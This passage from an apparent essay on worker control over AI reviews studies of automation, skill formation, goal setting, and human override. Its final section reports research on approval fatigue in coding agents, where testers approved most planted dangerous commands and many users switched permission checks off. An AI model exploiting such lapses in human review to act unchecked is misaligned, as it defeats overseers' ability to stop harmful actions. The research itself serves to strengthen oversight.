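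The trade-off looked much sharper in the six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, with a correlation of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This result is the usual basis for advising designers to let AI inform people but leave the decision to them. The evidence is thin, though, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group.

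The breakdown figures come from experiments in which the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand, as claims handlers would if their software went down for a morning. An overseer like the claims handler more often faces an AI that keeps running but is wrong. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, and its evidence on situation awareness was mixed. Five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

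### The dispute over experts

Most of the people in those 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the four studies with other participants, including air traffic controllers and airline pilots. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only the study of air traffic controllers tested what happened after a breakdown, and it found that the degree of automation had no effect.

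In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operating crews on realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, with different amounts of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation. Neither workload nor performance when something failed changed in the way the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test, because the computer system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working when a valve in the simulated plant failed. A system that helps people manage faults could easily improve their performance when it doesn't fail itself. The study also didn't measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition. It measured awareness by asking which readings mattered, but someone can know that a valve's position is important without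 knowing whether the valve is open.

The crews' own ratings are harder to interpret. They followed the predicted trend, with crews feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance hadn't suffered, but Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight.

Both sides can be right about different failures. The nuclear crews resemble a claims handler whose copilot works well but whose claim is unusual, and more automation did them no visible harm. The study can't show whether they would have noticed if the computer had guided them through the wrong steps. It also can't show what happens to skill over time, because licensed operators bring years of practice that a few simulator sessions can't undo. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) also studied experts in a complex simulation and confirmed some of the laboratory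 findings. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether the effect applies to complex real work.

### Operators who fix their own machines

Studies in factories gave people more control over method. Wall, Corbett and colleagues compared two ways to staff computer-controlled machines in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance* (1990). Under specialist control, operators run and watch the machine and call an engineer when something goes wrong, while under operator control they deal with most problems themselves.

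In one study, a factory shifted control of its computer-controlled assembly machines from specialists to the machines' operators. The machines then stood idle for less time, and the improvement was greatest on those with the most operating problems. The operators also reported feeling less pressure and getting more satisfaction from the work itself. In 1992, Wall, Jackson and Davids reported that downtime also fell on a robotics line whose operators gained more control.

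Operators who fix faults themselves can restart a machine sooner than an engineer who has to walk across the site, which shortens stoppages but doesn't show that the operators understand the machine better. They also see what causes the faults and may learn to prevent them, which should make stoppages rarer too. Jackson and Wall examined this in 1991 and attributed the gain mainly to prevention. The operators had watched the same machines before the change without learning to prevent the faults, so this finding supports the idea that control over method builds understanding.

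The change gave operators more variety and responsibility along with more control, so any of these could have raised their satisfaction. A jammed machine is also obvious in a way that a wrongly refused claim isn't. Preventing faults is closer to oversight, since it depends on noticing small signs before the machine stops.

The insurer faces the same choice when its copilot keeps treating the word "corrosion" as proof of a slow leak. Under specialist control, the handler reports the problem to the software team and keeps correcting drafts until someone fixes it. Under operator control, the handler can change the copilot's instructions, test them on twenty old claims and see what else changes. This no longer requires an engineer, because language models take instructions in ordinary English. Doing this a few times would probably teach a handler a lot about where the AI goes wrong, though a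 careless change could spoil everyone's drafts.

### Checking snowshoes without the AI

*Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2024) tested how having AI make decisions for people affects their skill and motivation. In the study, 102 students worked at a replica of a snowshoe assembly line. Each played the last of four workers, who checks for earlier mistakes and finishes the snowshoe if there are none. They trained on 30 snowshoes, six of them defective.

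Some participants trained without AI. Others got the AI's suggestion about whether there was a defect but made the decision themselves. This AI missed one of the six defects, and participants knew roughly how reliable it was. In the fully automated version, the AI was always right and participants had to follow its decision.

The researchers then took the AI away and gave some participants another 30 snowshoes. Those who had trained with full automation detected errors less accurately than those who had made the decision themselves (p = 0.022). People who had trained with suggestions did as well as people who had trained alone. The type of training explained 30% of the variation in accuracy that the model's other terms did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.30). That is a large effect, but the comparison involved only about thirty people, so the true figure could be quite different.

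All the participants were told before training that they would not have the AI afterward. They therefore had good reason to study the defects, but the fully automated group still learned less.

The effects on motivation during training were smaller.

| Measure | Partial eta squared | Partly compared with fully automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of autonomy | 0.08 | Higher |
| Finding the task worthwhile (identified motivation) | 0.07 | Higher |
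| Steadiness of physical effort, from a sensor vest | 0.25 | Steadier |
| Enjoying the task for itself (intrinsic motivation) | Not significant | No clear difference |
| Feeling of competence | Not significant | No clear difference |

People who kept the decision felt more autonomous and found the task more worthwhile than people under full automation, but they didn't enjoy it more. They didn't differ significantly from people who had no AI in how autonomous they felt or how worthwhile they found the task. The experiment therefore gives a reason to prefer partial to full automation, but it doesn't show that partial automation makes a job better than having no AI.

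The two AI versions also differed in accuracy, which makes the results harder to interpret. People have a reason to look at every snowshoe if the AI misses one defect in six, but not if it is always right. To test whether making the decision itself matters, the researchers would have to give both groups an equally fallible AI and see whether people who must follow a decision they know is wrong still learn from it.

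*Safeguarding worker psychosocial well-being in the age of AI* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 102 participants on a replica manufacturing line. It proposes that automating some of a decision can support people's sense of meaning, autonomy, competence, motivation and engagement, but that these benefits can decline once automation passes a critical boundary. It recommends systems in which workers confirm or override the AI's choice. The 2024 experiment was part of a larger one and had the same number of participants, so the two papers may be reporting on the same people.

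But confirming a choice is a small part of the method. On the snowshoe line, the person who decides is holding the snowshoe and can look at it for a few more seconds. The handler on the eleven-minute timer also has a button for rejecting the AI's decision, but gets much less practice from using it.

### Learning from a language model

Studies of people using language models have found both weaker learning and lasting gains. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete programming tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken right afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill they would need most to find mistakes in an AI's code.

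How much the assisted developers learned varied with how they used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it produced, tended to do well in the quiz, while those who handed over the programming did badly. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able ones may have chosen the better way. Still, the pattern suggests that control over method can hurt learning as easily as help it, because people can choose to skip the part that teaches them.

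Something similar may happen with writing. *Sustainable AI* cites a 2025 study from the MIT Media Lab in which people who wrote essays with a language model felt less ownership of their work and struggled to quote it accurately. A handler who can't remember what was in a refusal letter from an hour ago will find it hard to defend it to the customer by phone.

The best-known evidence of productivity gains comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied more than 5,000 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages from 2020. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and agents could use, change or ignore them. Ranjit and colleagues quote an average gain of roughly 14%, and say less experienced workers resolved about 35% more issues per hour. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster,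 and the quality of their work declined a little.

Agents who had already used the assistant kept part of these gains during system outages. They still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something from its suggestions. New agents had little practice to lose, and the assistant was trained on conversations in which good agents solved problems, so its suggestions could teach them some of what they might have learned by sitting next to a good agent.

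The support agents had to read each suggestion and decide whether it suited the customer, who would soon tell them if it didn't. Developers who handed over the programming could get working code without reading it closely. That may be why the agents learned and these developers didn't, though the studies also measured different things. Resolving more chats per hour suggests that agents knew the usual answers. The debugging questions tested whether developers could tell why something was wrong, which is closer to oversight. Neither study included a test of how many deliberately planted errors people caught in the AI's output.

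The small loss of quality among the best agents matters for the same reason. These agents were the most able to judge the suggestions, but they may have used them instead of better replies of their own. An insurer that looked only at its average results would consider the copilot a success. It might do better to give the copilot to new handlers first, let experienced handlers decide when to use it, and occasionally test whether the new ones can manage without it.

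### Who gets the interesting part

Working with AI can affect how people feel about the tasks they do afterwards. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants. People did a task such as writing a social media post, with or without a language model, and then a different task. The model improved their work on the first task, but people who then worked alone did no better on the second than people who had never used it, and were also less motivated by the work itself and more bored.

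Participants' sense of control rose when they went from working with the model to working alone, while their motivation fell. A lack of control therefore can't explain why they were bored on the second task. Perhaps ordinary writing feels slow after a model has produced paragraphs in seconds. The experiments were short and the work wasn't the participants' career, but an insurer that wants its handlers to do every tenth claim by hand might find that the practice keeps them alert to the AI's mistakes but that they hate it.

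People who use AI in their jobs seem less prone to burnout when they have a say in how they work. *From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2026) surveyed 442 software professionals. Those with more AI-related pressure and heavier workloads reported more burnout, measured by four statements on matters such as exhaustion, loss of interest and job insecurity. Those with more autonomy and more time to learn the tools reported less burnout. The autonomy questions included whether people could influence how they carried out their tasks, which is close to control over method.

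The survey took place at a single point in time, so burnout might also make people feel less free. The analysis grouped autonomy with learning resources, and one could matter more than the other. A developer who is free to use any tool but has no time to learn one has control over method without the skill, like the new claims handler.

People may also mind losing particular tasks more than they mind the AI's role. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, cite research by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when an AI decided which tasks to pass to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. They also cite a study of a customer service department that automated its simple requests. Employees found more meaning in the emotional support they gave, but they missed the easy tasks that had given them a break. A claims handler who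 gets only disputed claims and angry customers might feel the same.

Ranjit and colleagues asked 202 US workers to rate 171 computer-based tasks that they knew well. Tasks with high exposure to AI, meaning that AI could plausibly do them or greatly speed them up, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while tasks with low exposure scored higher on contact with other people and emotional awareness. The tasks that people associate with a sense of agency may therefore be among the first that AI can take over, even though employers often assume that AI will take the dull work and leave the rest.

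The researchers used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. The models' ratings matched the human ratings moderately to highly, but they are still predictions of what workers would say. The measure of exposure also comes from patents, which show what inventors are working on, not what employers have bought. Exposure also doesn't determine how the work will change. A handler who enjoys working out how a pipe failed could lose that task to the copilot, or could have more time for it by giving the copilot the letters and data entry.

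Earlier research that Ranjit and colleagues review suggests that people would choose the second arrangement, because they tend to want to keep tasks they find meaningful and are more willing to give up the rest. If handlers could choose what to delegate, they would probably enjoy their work more and stay in practice at the parts they like. But they would give the AI the parts they find tedious, such as comparing exclusions line by line, and would gradually become worse at spotting its mistakes in those parts.

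## Control over goals

A claims handler can choose which parts of the job to give to the AI and still have no say in what the job should achieve. Losing control over goals is harder to notice than losing control over pace or method, because people use the word "goal" to mean at least four different things.

The purpose is what the work is for, which at the insurer is paying customers what their policies promise. The target is how much work people have to do, such as closing 38 claims a day. The standard is how good the work has to be, for example whether one sign of a slow leak is enough to refuse a claim. The instruction is what someone tells the AI to do, such as "draft a decision on this claim and explain it in plain English".

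A person can control the instruction without controlling the other three, though the difference is easy to miss. A handler with the copilot may write sixty prompts a day, wording each one freely, but have no say in the manager's target of 38 closed claims. The target will probably affect the prompts too, since few people in a hurry ask an AI for the best argument against its own draft. Conversely, a handler could sit on the committee that sets the target, while the software sends the AI a fixed prompt that no handler has seen.

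### Who holds which goal

| Goal | Example | Who usually sets it | What AI can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay what the policy promises | Directors, within the law | Little, unless the software pursues something else, such as low payouts |
| Target | 38 closed claims a day | Manager | Software can recalculate the number every month |
| Standard | What counts as a sound refusal | Manager, often with experienced handlers | Software can score decisions, and the AI's drafts can become the norm |
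| Instruction | "Draft a decision on this claim" | Handler | The insurer's software team and the AI's developer can add instructions that the handler doesn't see |

Software can set a target without any person choosing the number. Suppose the daily target for claims handlers is whatever the faster half of them averaged last month. When those handlers speed up, everyone's next target rises. If the formula produces a target of 41 claims, a handler who thinks that is too many may not find anyone to argue with, because whoever chose the formula didn't choose that number.

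The developer mostly influences the standard. Before the insurer buys the model, the developer has trained it towards a certain idea of a good answer. If that training makes the model's letters long and cautious, and handlers mostly accept them, such letters become the insurer's standard.

Researchers call part of this algorithmic goal setting. Alvarado uses the term in *The Impact of Perceived Algorithmic Goal Setting on Job Satisfaction* for algorithms that assign tasks, organise people's work or set performance targets. That definition covers control over both sequence and goals, so a survey based on it can't show which of the two matters.

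### Do people have to help set their own targets?

In the 1980s, two psychologists disagreed about whether people work harder towards a goal they helped set. Gary Latham argued that helping to set a goal made no substantial difference to commitment or performance. Miriam Erez argued that people accept a goal more readily after discussing it in a group, and that this acceptance improves their performance. Both had experiments to support their views. *It was science at its best*, a retrospective by SIOP, the American society for work psychologists, describes how they settled the dispute. They systematically reviewed each other's studies, then designed new experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator.

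Latham, Erez and Locke published the results in 1988 as *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments*. Much of the disagreement came from how the experimenters had assigned goals. Latham's experimenters had given people a reason for the goal, while Erez's had only told them what it was. People who were assigned a goal and given a reason for it performed about as well as people who had helped to set one, but those given no reason performed worse.

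An insurer that needs 38 claims a day because customers are waiting nine weeks for an answer can therefore give staff that reason and expect about as much work as if it had negotiated the number with them. This weakens the argument that employers should share control over targets because sharing it raises output. A target set by a formula can be harder to justify. If the target is 41 claims because the faster half of the office averaged 41 last month, that reason may not persuade the slower half.

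The experiments measured commitment and performance on short tasks, so they don't show how working towards a goal for a year affects wellbeing. *The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance*, a report from the same period, notes that besides greater effort, theorists expected participation to increase people's satisfaction with the work and their understanding of it, and cites some support for these two benefits. Understanding could matter for oversight, because a handler who helped to set the target knows that it is based on most claims being simple, and will recognise a week in which they aren't.

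### Goals that software writes or judges

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 people to reflect on their past year. Some then wrote three goals for themselves, while the others received three goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals scored far higher (by 2.26 standard deviations) on a standard checklist, which asks, for example, whether a goal is specific and measurable.

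People nevertheless felt less ownership of the model's goals (by 1.38 standard deviations), were less committed to them (1.19) and thought them less important (1.13). Two weeks later, 46.6% of them had acted on at least two of their goals, compared with 72.8% of the people who had written their own. The weaker sense of ownership statistically accounted for all of the loss of motivation and part of the difference in action. Ownership fell most among people with little confidence in their own abilities, who are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

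These were personal goals, with no manager or pay involved. A claims handler will try to close 38 claims whether or not the target feels like their own, so the drop in action probably wouldn't carry over to an insurance office. The drop in motivation might, and motivation is one part of wellbeing. The result also goes beyond the 1988 experiments, because the model based its goals on what people had written about their own lives, and that wasn't enough to make the goals feel like theirs.

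Software can also judge whether work meets the standard. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 US volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity that works against food insecurity, and varied whether a person or an AI would evaluate the messages. Volunteers who cared little about the cause put in 11–14% less effort when the evaluator was an AI. The type of evaluator made no difference to the effort of those who cared strongly. People who share the purpose of the work may therefore mind less who judges it, at least in a single session of unpaid work. However, the experiment concerned effort, and people may work just as hard even if they resent the evaluator.

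Most of the evidence on software that sets targets comes from gig work, where targets are hard to separate from pace. *Life against algorithmic management*, a study of burnout among food delivery riders, describes platforms that frequently shorten delivery times, which forces riders to rush and lowers their job satisfaction. These riders control neither their speed nor what counts as on time, and either could explain the lower satisfaction. *Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing* describes workers who keep adjusting their behaviour to meet the algorithm's targets and come to feel alienated from the work. It also describes how automatic task assignment can free people to concentrate on the more valuable parts of the job.

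There is less research on ordinary workplaces. Alvarado's review found no studies of how algorithmic goal setting affects job satisfaction there. It does mention factories where planning algorithms helped to meet deadlines but left employees with simpler tasks and fewer problems to solve. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* describes the evidence on algorithmic management and wellbeing as fragmented, though most of it links these systems to less autonomy and faster work.

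Software can also set conflicting goals. The handler on the timer has to close 38 claims and keep customers from reopening them, but the second goal takes more time than the first allows. Job-stress researchers call this role conflict, and it predicts mental distress. If the handler had a say in the goals, they could at least ask which comes first.

### The employer's case

Employers have good reasons to set goals themselves. The insurer pays the claims and answers to the regulator if it handles them badly. Two customers with the same policy and the same damage from a slow leak should get the same answer, which they won't if each handler applies a different standard. Handlers who chose their own targets might also choose easy ones and leave customers waiting for their money.

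Goals can also help the people who receive them. The delivery drivers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues had a clearer idea of what the job required under stricter algorithmic control, and this was linked to higher wellbeing. The economics reference site IZA World of Labor describes goals, whether managers assign them or workers choose them, as a way to raise productivity without relying only on performance pay. It also warns that badly chosen goals can do harm. Critics of Locke and Latham give this warning more forcefully in *Good scholarship goal setting and scholars gone wild*, comparing goal setting to a potent medication that needs careful prescription and close monitoring.

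This is a strong case for letting the employer decide the purpose and for having one standard for everyone, but it doesn't show that managers should write the standard alone. The handlers know which claims take twelve minutes and which signs of a slow leak are unreliable, and a target or standard that ignores what they know will be worse for the insurer too. Control over goals means having a say in them, so an employer can give people some control and still make the final decision.

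### Meaningful human control

Whether oversight depends on control over goals is partly a question of whose goals the AI is supposed to serve. The most developed answer comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force but nobody had a detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person's presence isn't enough for meaningful control, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

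The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. People can check this by asking what the system would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

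The insurer's AI may be relying on the word "corrosion" rather than on how fast the water escaped. The insurer can check this by editing old files. It could add the word to the report on a joint that gave way overnight and remove it from the report on a slow leak. If the AI's decisions follow the word regardless of how fast the water escaped, the AI isn't tracking the facts. To test whether the AI also tracks people's reasons, the insurer could adopt a new policy, such as giving customers the benefit of the doubt when two plumbers disagree. The AI's decisions on those claims should then change, and its decisions on other claims should stay the same.

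The tracing condition requires that someone involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

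The insurer could easily end up in the same position. Its software team knows that the AI overreacts to "corrosion" but assumes handlers catch the bad refusals. The handlers know that customers will blame whoever signed the letter, but they assume the team would have fixed such an obvious fault. Each group meets only half of the condition. Telling the handlers about the fault would help if they also had the time and authority to act on it.

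Neither condition requires the handler to have a say in the goals. The relevant reasons can belong to a designer, a manager or a legislator, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. Suppose the directors have the AI refuse every doubtful claim because few customers appeal. If they understand exactly what this does and know that people may blame them for it, the system could meet both conditions while treating customers badly.

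The handler in that company can still oversee the AI in a limited sense, by noticing when it departs from the directors' policy, as long as someone has told them the policy. But they can't correct a refusal that follows the policy and is unfair. People need to know the goals to catch the AI's mistakes, and they can learn them from a clear explanation, but to correct a mistake in the goals themselves they need a say in setting them. People who help to set a standard may also get better at spotting violations of it, but none of these studies tested that.

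### What a stated goal leaves out

One objection to relying on goals is that no stated goal includes everything the person cares about. Suppose the handler tells an agent to clear the backlog of small water claims under the usual rules, which allow the insurer to refuse a claim if a receipt is missing. Handlers have always ignored that rule for items like a £30 bucket and mop, but they never needed to write the exception down. The agent refuses 90 claims over missing receipts. This clears part of the backlog and breaks no rules, but the handler strongly objects to the refusals.

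Longer instructions help only with problems someone has already thought of. The insurer wouldn't think to tell its AI not to rely on the word "corrosion" until someone had noticed the AI doing so.

The usual reply is that people can revise goals as the work proceeds. If the handler saw that four of the agent's first twenty decisions were refusals over trivial receipts, he or she could add a sentence to the instruction. People often find out what they want by seeing something they don't want, and they have always instructed new colleagues this way. Revision makes the objection much less serious when the work comes in small batches and mistakes are easy to undo.

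It works less well when the agent sends 400 letters overnight, because the handler learns only after some customers have been wrongly refused. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer another remedy: change the system's surroundings so that it meets fewer hard cases. They suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't yet deal safely with cyclists. The insurer could similarly give the agent only claims with one plumber's report and a complete set of receipts.

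The handler also needs the power to revise the goal that is causing the trouble. If the agent's refusals suit the insurer because a refused claim counts as closed, the problem is the target, and changing the prompt won't fix it. A handler who sees only the number of closed claims won't know that the goal needs revising, so control over goals may not be enough by itself.

### What workers say they want to keep

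Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about tasks they knew from their own jobs. For each task, workers rated how much they wanted an AI to do it for them and how much collaboration between themselves and the AI it would need. The second rating uses the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
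| H1 | The AI does the whole task on its own |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input to do its best work |
| H3 | The AI and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task successfully |
| H5 | The AI can't function without continuous human involvement |

Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the 844 tasks, even after thinking about job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. But they generally wanted to stay involved. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group that mainly chose H5. The study also asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement each task needed. Workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks and agreed with them on 26.9%.

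The recorded interviews are more relevant to control over goals. In them, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their work. Most of their concerns were about unreliable AI or losing their jobs, but about one in six of these workers mentioned a lack of human qualities, a category that included losing creative control and a say in decisions. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1% of tasks. One participant welcomed AI for research and efficiency but added, "I create my design by myself."

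The scale can't show whether workers want to keep control over goals. It measures how much collaboration a task would need to go well, and a person can be heavily involved in a task while someone else sets its target and standard. The handler on the timer might well rate claims decisions H4, correctly, and still have a quota of 38. The ratings also date from January to May 2025, when agents could do much less than they can now, so the experts' judgements of which tasks need a person are more out of date than the workers' wishes.

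In a more recent US poll, over 90% of 1,588 respondents supported human oversight of employment decisions that involve AI, according to Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA*. Such oversight would put a person in charge of the software that judges people at work, but that person could be a manager with the same targets.

### When a group holds the control

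Workers may find it easier to have a say in purposes, targets and standards as a group. These usually apply to everyone in an office, and an employer can ignore one handler who objects to a quota more easily than two hundred who refuse to sign a contract.

In the United States, such a say would normally come through a union contract. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed 1,634 union members in early 2025 for *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*. About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, and 42% didn't know whether it had any. The most common provision, reported by 23%, required employers to notify workers before introducing new monitoring tools. Just over half of the members with any provision reported only one or two, according to the appendix that the Washington Center for Equitable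 Growth published with the survey. The share reporting a provision ranged from 17% in AFSCME, a union of public employees, to 55% in SEIU, a union of service workers.

Members with such provisions were more likely to say they had meaningful input into how their workplace uses technology. The contract may not be the cause, because a strong union could win both the provisions and the input. Across all members, 38% agreed that they had such input and 34% disagreed, and the most common single answer was "strongly disagree". About a quarter understood how tracking tools affected their jobs but said they had no input, which Hertel-Fernandez calls the "knowledge-input gap".

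The survey covered six kinds of provision: notice, explanation, limits on data, access to data, correction of data, and the right to dispute decisions based on it. None concerns what the target is. A handler with all six could learn how the software counts closed claims, have a wrong count corrected, and contest a warning for missing the quota, but would still have to close 38 claims a day. Some contracts may limit quotas in clauses the survey didn't cover.

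Unions are also bargaining over language models. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, its president told Axios (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026). Its members at Politico forced management into arbitration over AI in the newsroom. But nearly 90% of the US workforce has no union.

European law also gives some workers a say in other ways, such as through German works councils' specific rights over AI. *Worker participation and representation* (Molina, Caprile and colleagues, 2024), a report for the EU's workplace safety agency, describes a Swedish mining company and a Danish manufacturer where workers' representatives helped design AI-based management systems. Their involvement helped prevent risks to workers. The report also describes two small Spanish cooperatives of delivery riders that use algorithmic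 management under human supervision, with extra safeguards for the riders. These accounts rest mostly on documents, and companies that involve their workers probably treat them better in other ways too. Still, the cooperatives are a useful contrast to the delivery platforms because they use the same kind of software for a different purpose.

Workers can gain control over their goals as a group and still have little as individuals. If the union negotiates the quota down to 30, a handler who would rather do 45 on good days and 15 on bad ones still has to do 30. If a survey asked whether they can change their own objectives, that handler would truthfully answer no, and the researcher would record no control over goals even though the union had just won some for the office.

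## The power to stop or override, on paper and in practice

Even a handler whose union has won a fair quota will sometimes face a wrong AI decision. Rules about AI often provide for a human override in such cases.

Suppose the handler can, on paper, overrule the AI on every claim, but the insurer makes this hard in practice. The AI's decision appears on the screen without reasons, and the letter goes out ten seconds later unless the handler presses "reject". Rejecting a decision makes the claim late, which lowers the handler's score.

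### Is override a fifth kind of control?

The power to stop or override is in one respect separate from the other four kinds of control, because people can have either without the other. The handler with ten seconds to press the button has none of the other four. Another handler might choose the order, pace, method and goals of the work, but use an agent that sends its letters immediately and can't recall them.

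How useful the button is still depends on the other four kinds of control. Control over pace would give the handler time to read the second page of the plumber's report. Control over method would let them ask the AI for its reasons or telephone the plumber. Control over sequence would let them read the file and reach a verdict before seeing the AI's decision, and ten seconds would then be enough because they would only have to compare two answers. A say in the goals would let them argue that a justified rejection shouldn't count as a late claim.

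The penalty alone may keep people from using the button. Suppose a handler loses two points for a late claim and ten for a reopened one, and one in five wrongly refused customers gets the claim reopened. Letting through a refusal that is certainly wrong then loses the handler an average of two points, the same as stopping it and making the claim late. A handler who is 90% sure the refusal is wrong expects to lose 1.8 points by letting it through and two by stopping it. Handlers who stop it anyway accept a lower expected score to help the customer.

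Stopping a whole system takes less knowledge than correcting one of its decisions. A claims handler who sees an AI agent send 90 refusals over missing receipts can halt it without knowing how any of those claims should have been decided. The handler still has to notice the refusals in time. Halting also has to be safe, which it usually is when the system sends letters but may not be when it controls an aircraft.

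The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) takes a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The system must offer a way to intervene, which a button provides, but overseers also need information to judge the system's decisions, the agency to overrule them, and intentions that fit the role.

Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Polish job centres sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS describes them as having too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

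In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff targets undermined human review. Software compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their targets rewarded the number issued, and many processed them without a proper check. Giving staff more time per notice would have helped little as long as managers wanted a high volume.

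Overseers may also share the organisation's goals even when nobody has set them a target. The EDPS cites a study by Gaudeul and colleagues in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI. They were no more likely to follow a fair system than an unfair one, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

### Approval before action, or objection afterwards

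Under management by consent, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a machine can't act until a person agrees. Under management by exception, the machine can act on its own, but the person can object. Level 6, which gives the person a limited time to veto, is a form of management by exception, and so is the insurer's ten-second button.

Consent and exception differ most when the person does nothing. Suppose the agent finishes a letter every minute and the handler spends twenty minutes on the phone. When the call ends, twenty letters are waiting for approval under consent, whereas under exception they have all been sent.

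*Automation management strategies* (Olson and Sarter, 2000) reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent, where automation acts only after they approve, most often because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception, where automation acts unless they object, when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Letting a machine go ahead without approval is sensible for unimportant tasks but riskier under a heavy workload, because busy people are the least likely to notice that they should object. The pilots had reason to be wary, as 78.2% of them said automation had surprised them at some point.

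Consent has a different weakness, because people can agree to something they haven't understood. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents and decide whether to accept what the automation proposed. They varied the time pressure, the display and the kind of conflict hidden in the proposal. Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so approved actions they should have stopped.

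Waiting for consent can also do harm. A family with no working kitchen needs an emergency payment today, but it may sit in the handler's queue. If drafts arrive faster than anyone can read them, requiring consent creates a backlog. The insurer might therefore require consent for refusals but let small payments go out unless someone objects, because a wrong refusal can leave a customer with a ruined floor, while a wrong payment of £200 costs the insurer little.

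### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents have tested management by consent on a large scale. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were accepting 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

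A 97% approval rate could come from rubber-stamping or from careful review, because most commands are harmless. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, and users reject 3% of the harmless ones for other reasons. The approval rate would be about 97.0% if they caught none of the dangerous commands and 96.9% if they caught all of them. The rate is therefore almost useless for measuring how well people catch danger. Measuring that requires planting dangerous commands and counting how many of them users reject.

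In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked in a coding environment set up for the experiment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check caught 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught six that the check had missed.

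This is much better evidence of habitual approval than the 97%, though people at work might catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, because the code wasn't the testers' own and they had little to lose. The published results also leave out how often the testers rejected safe commands, and Anthropic was testing its own product to justify a change it wanted to make. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

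Many users had already given up their override. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let it run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. This suggests that these users did not much value making each decision themselves.

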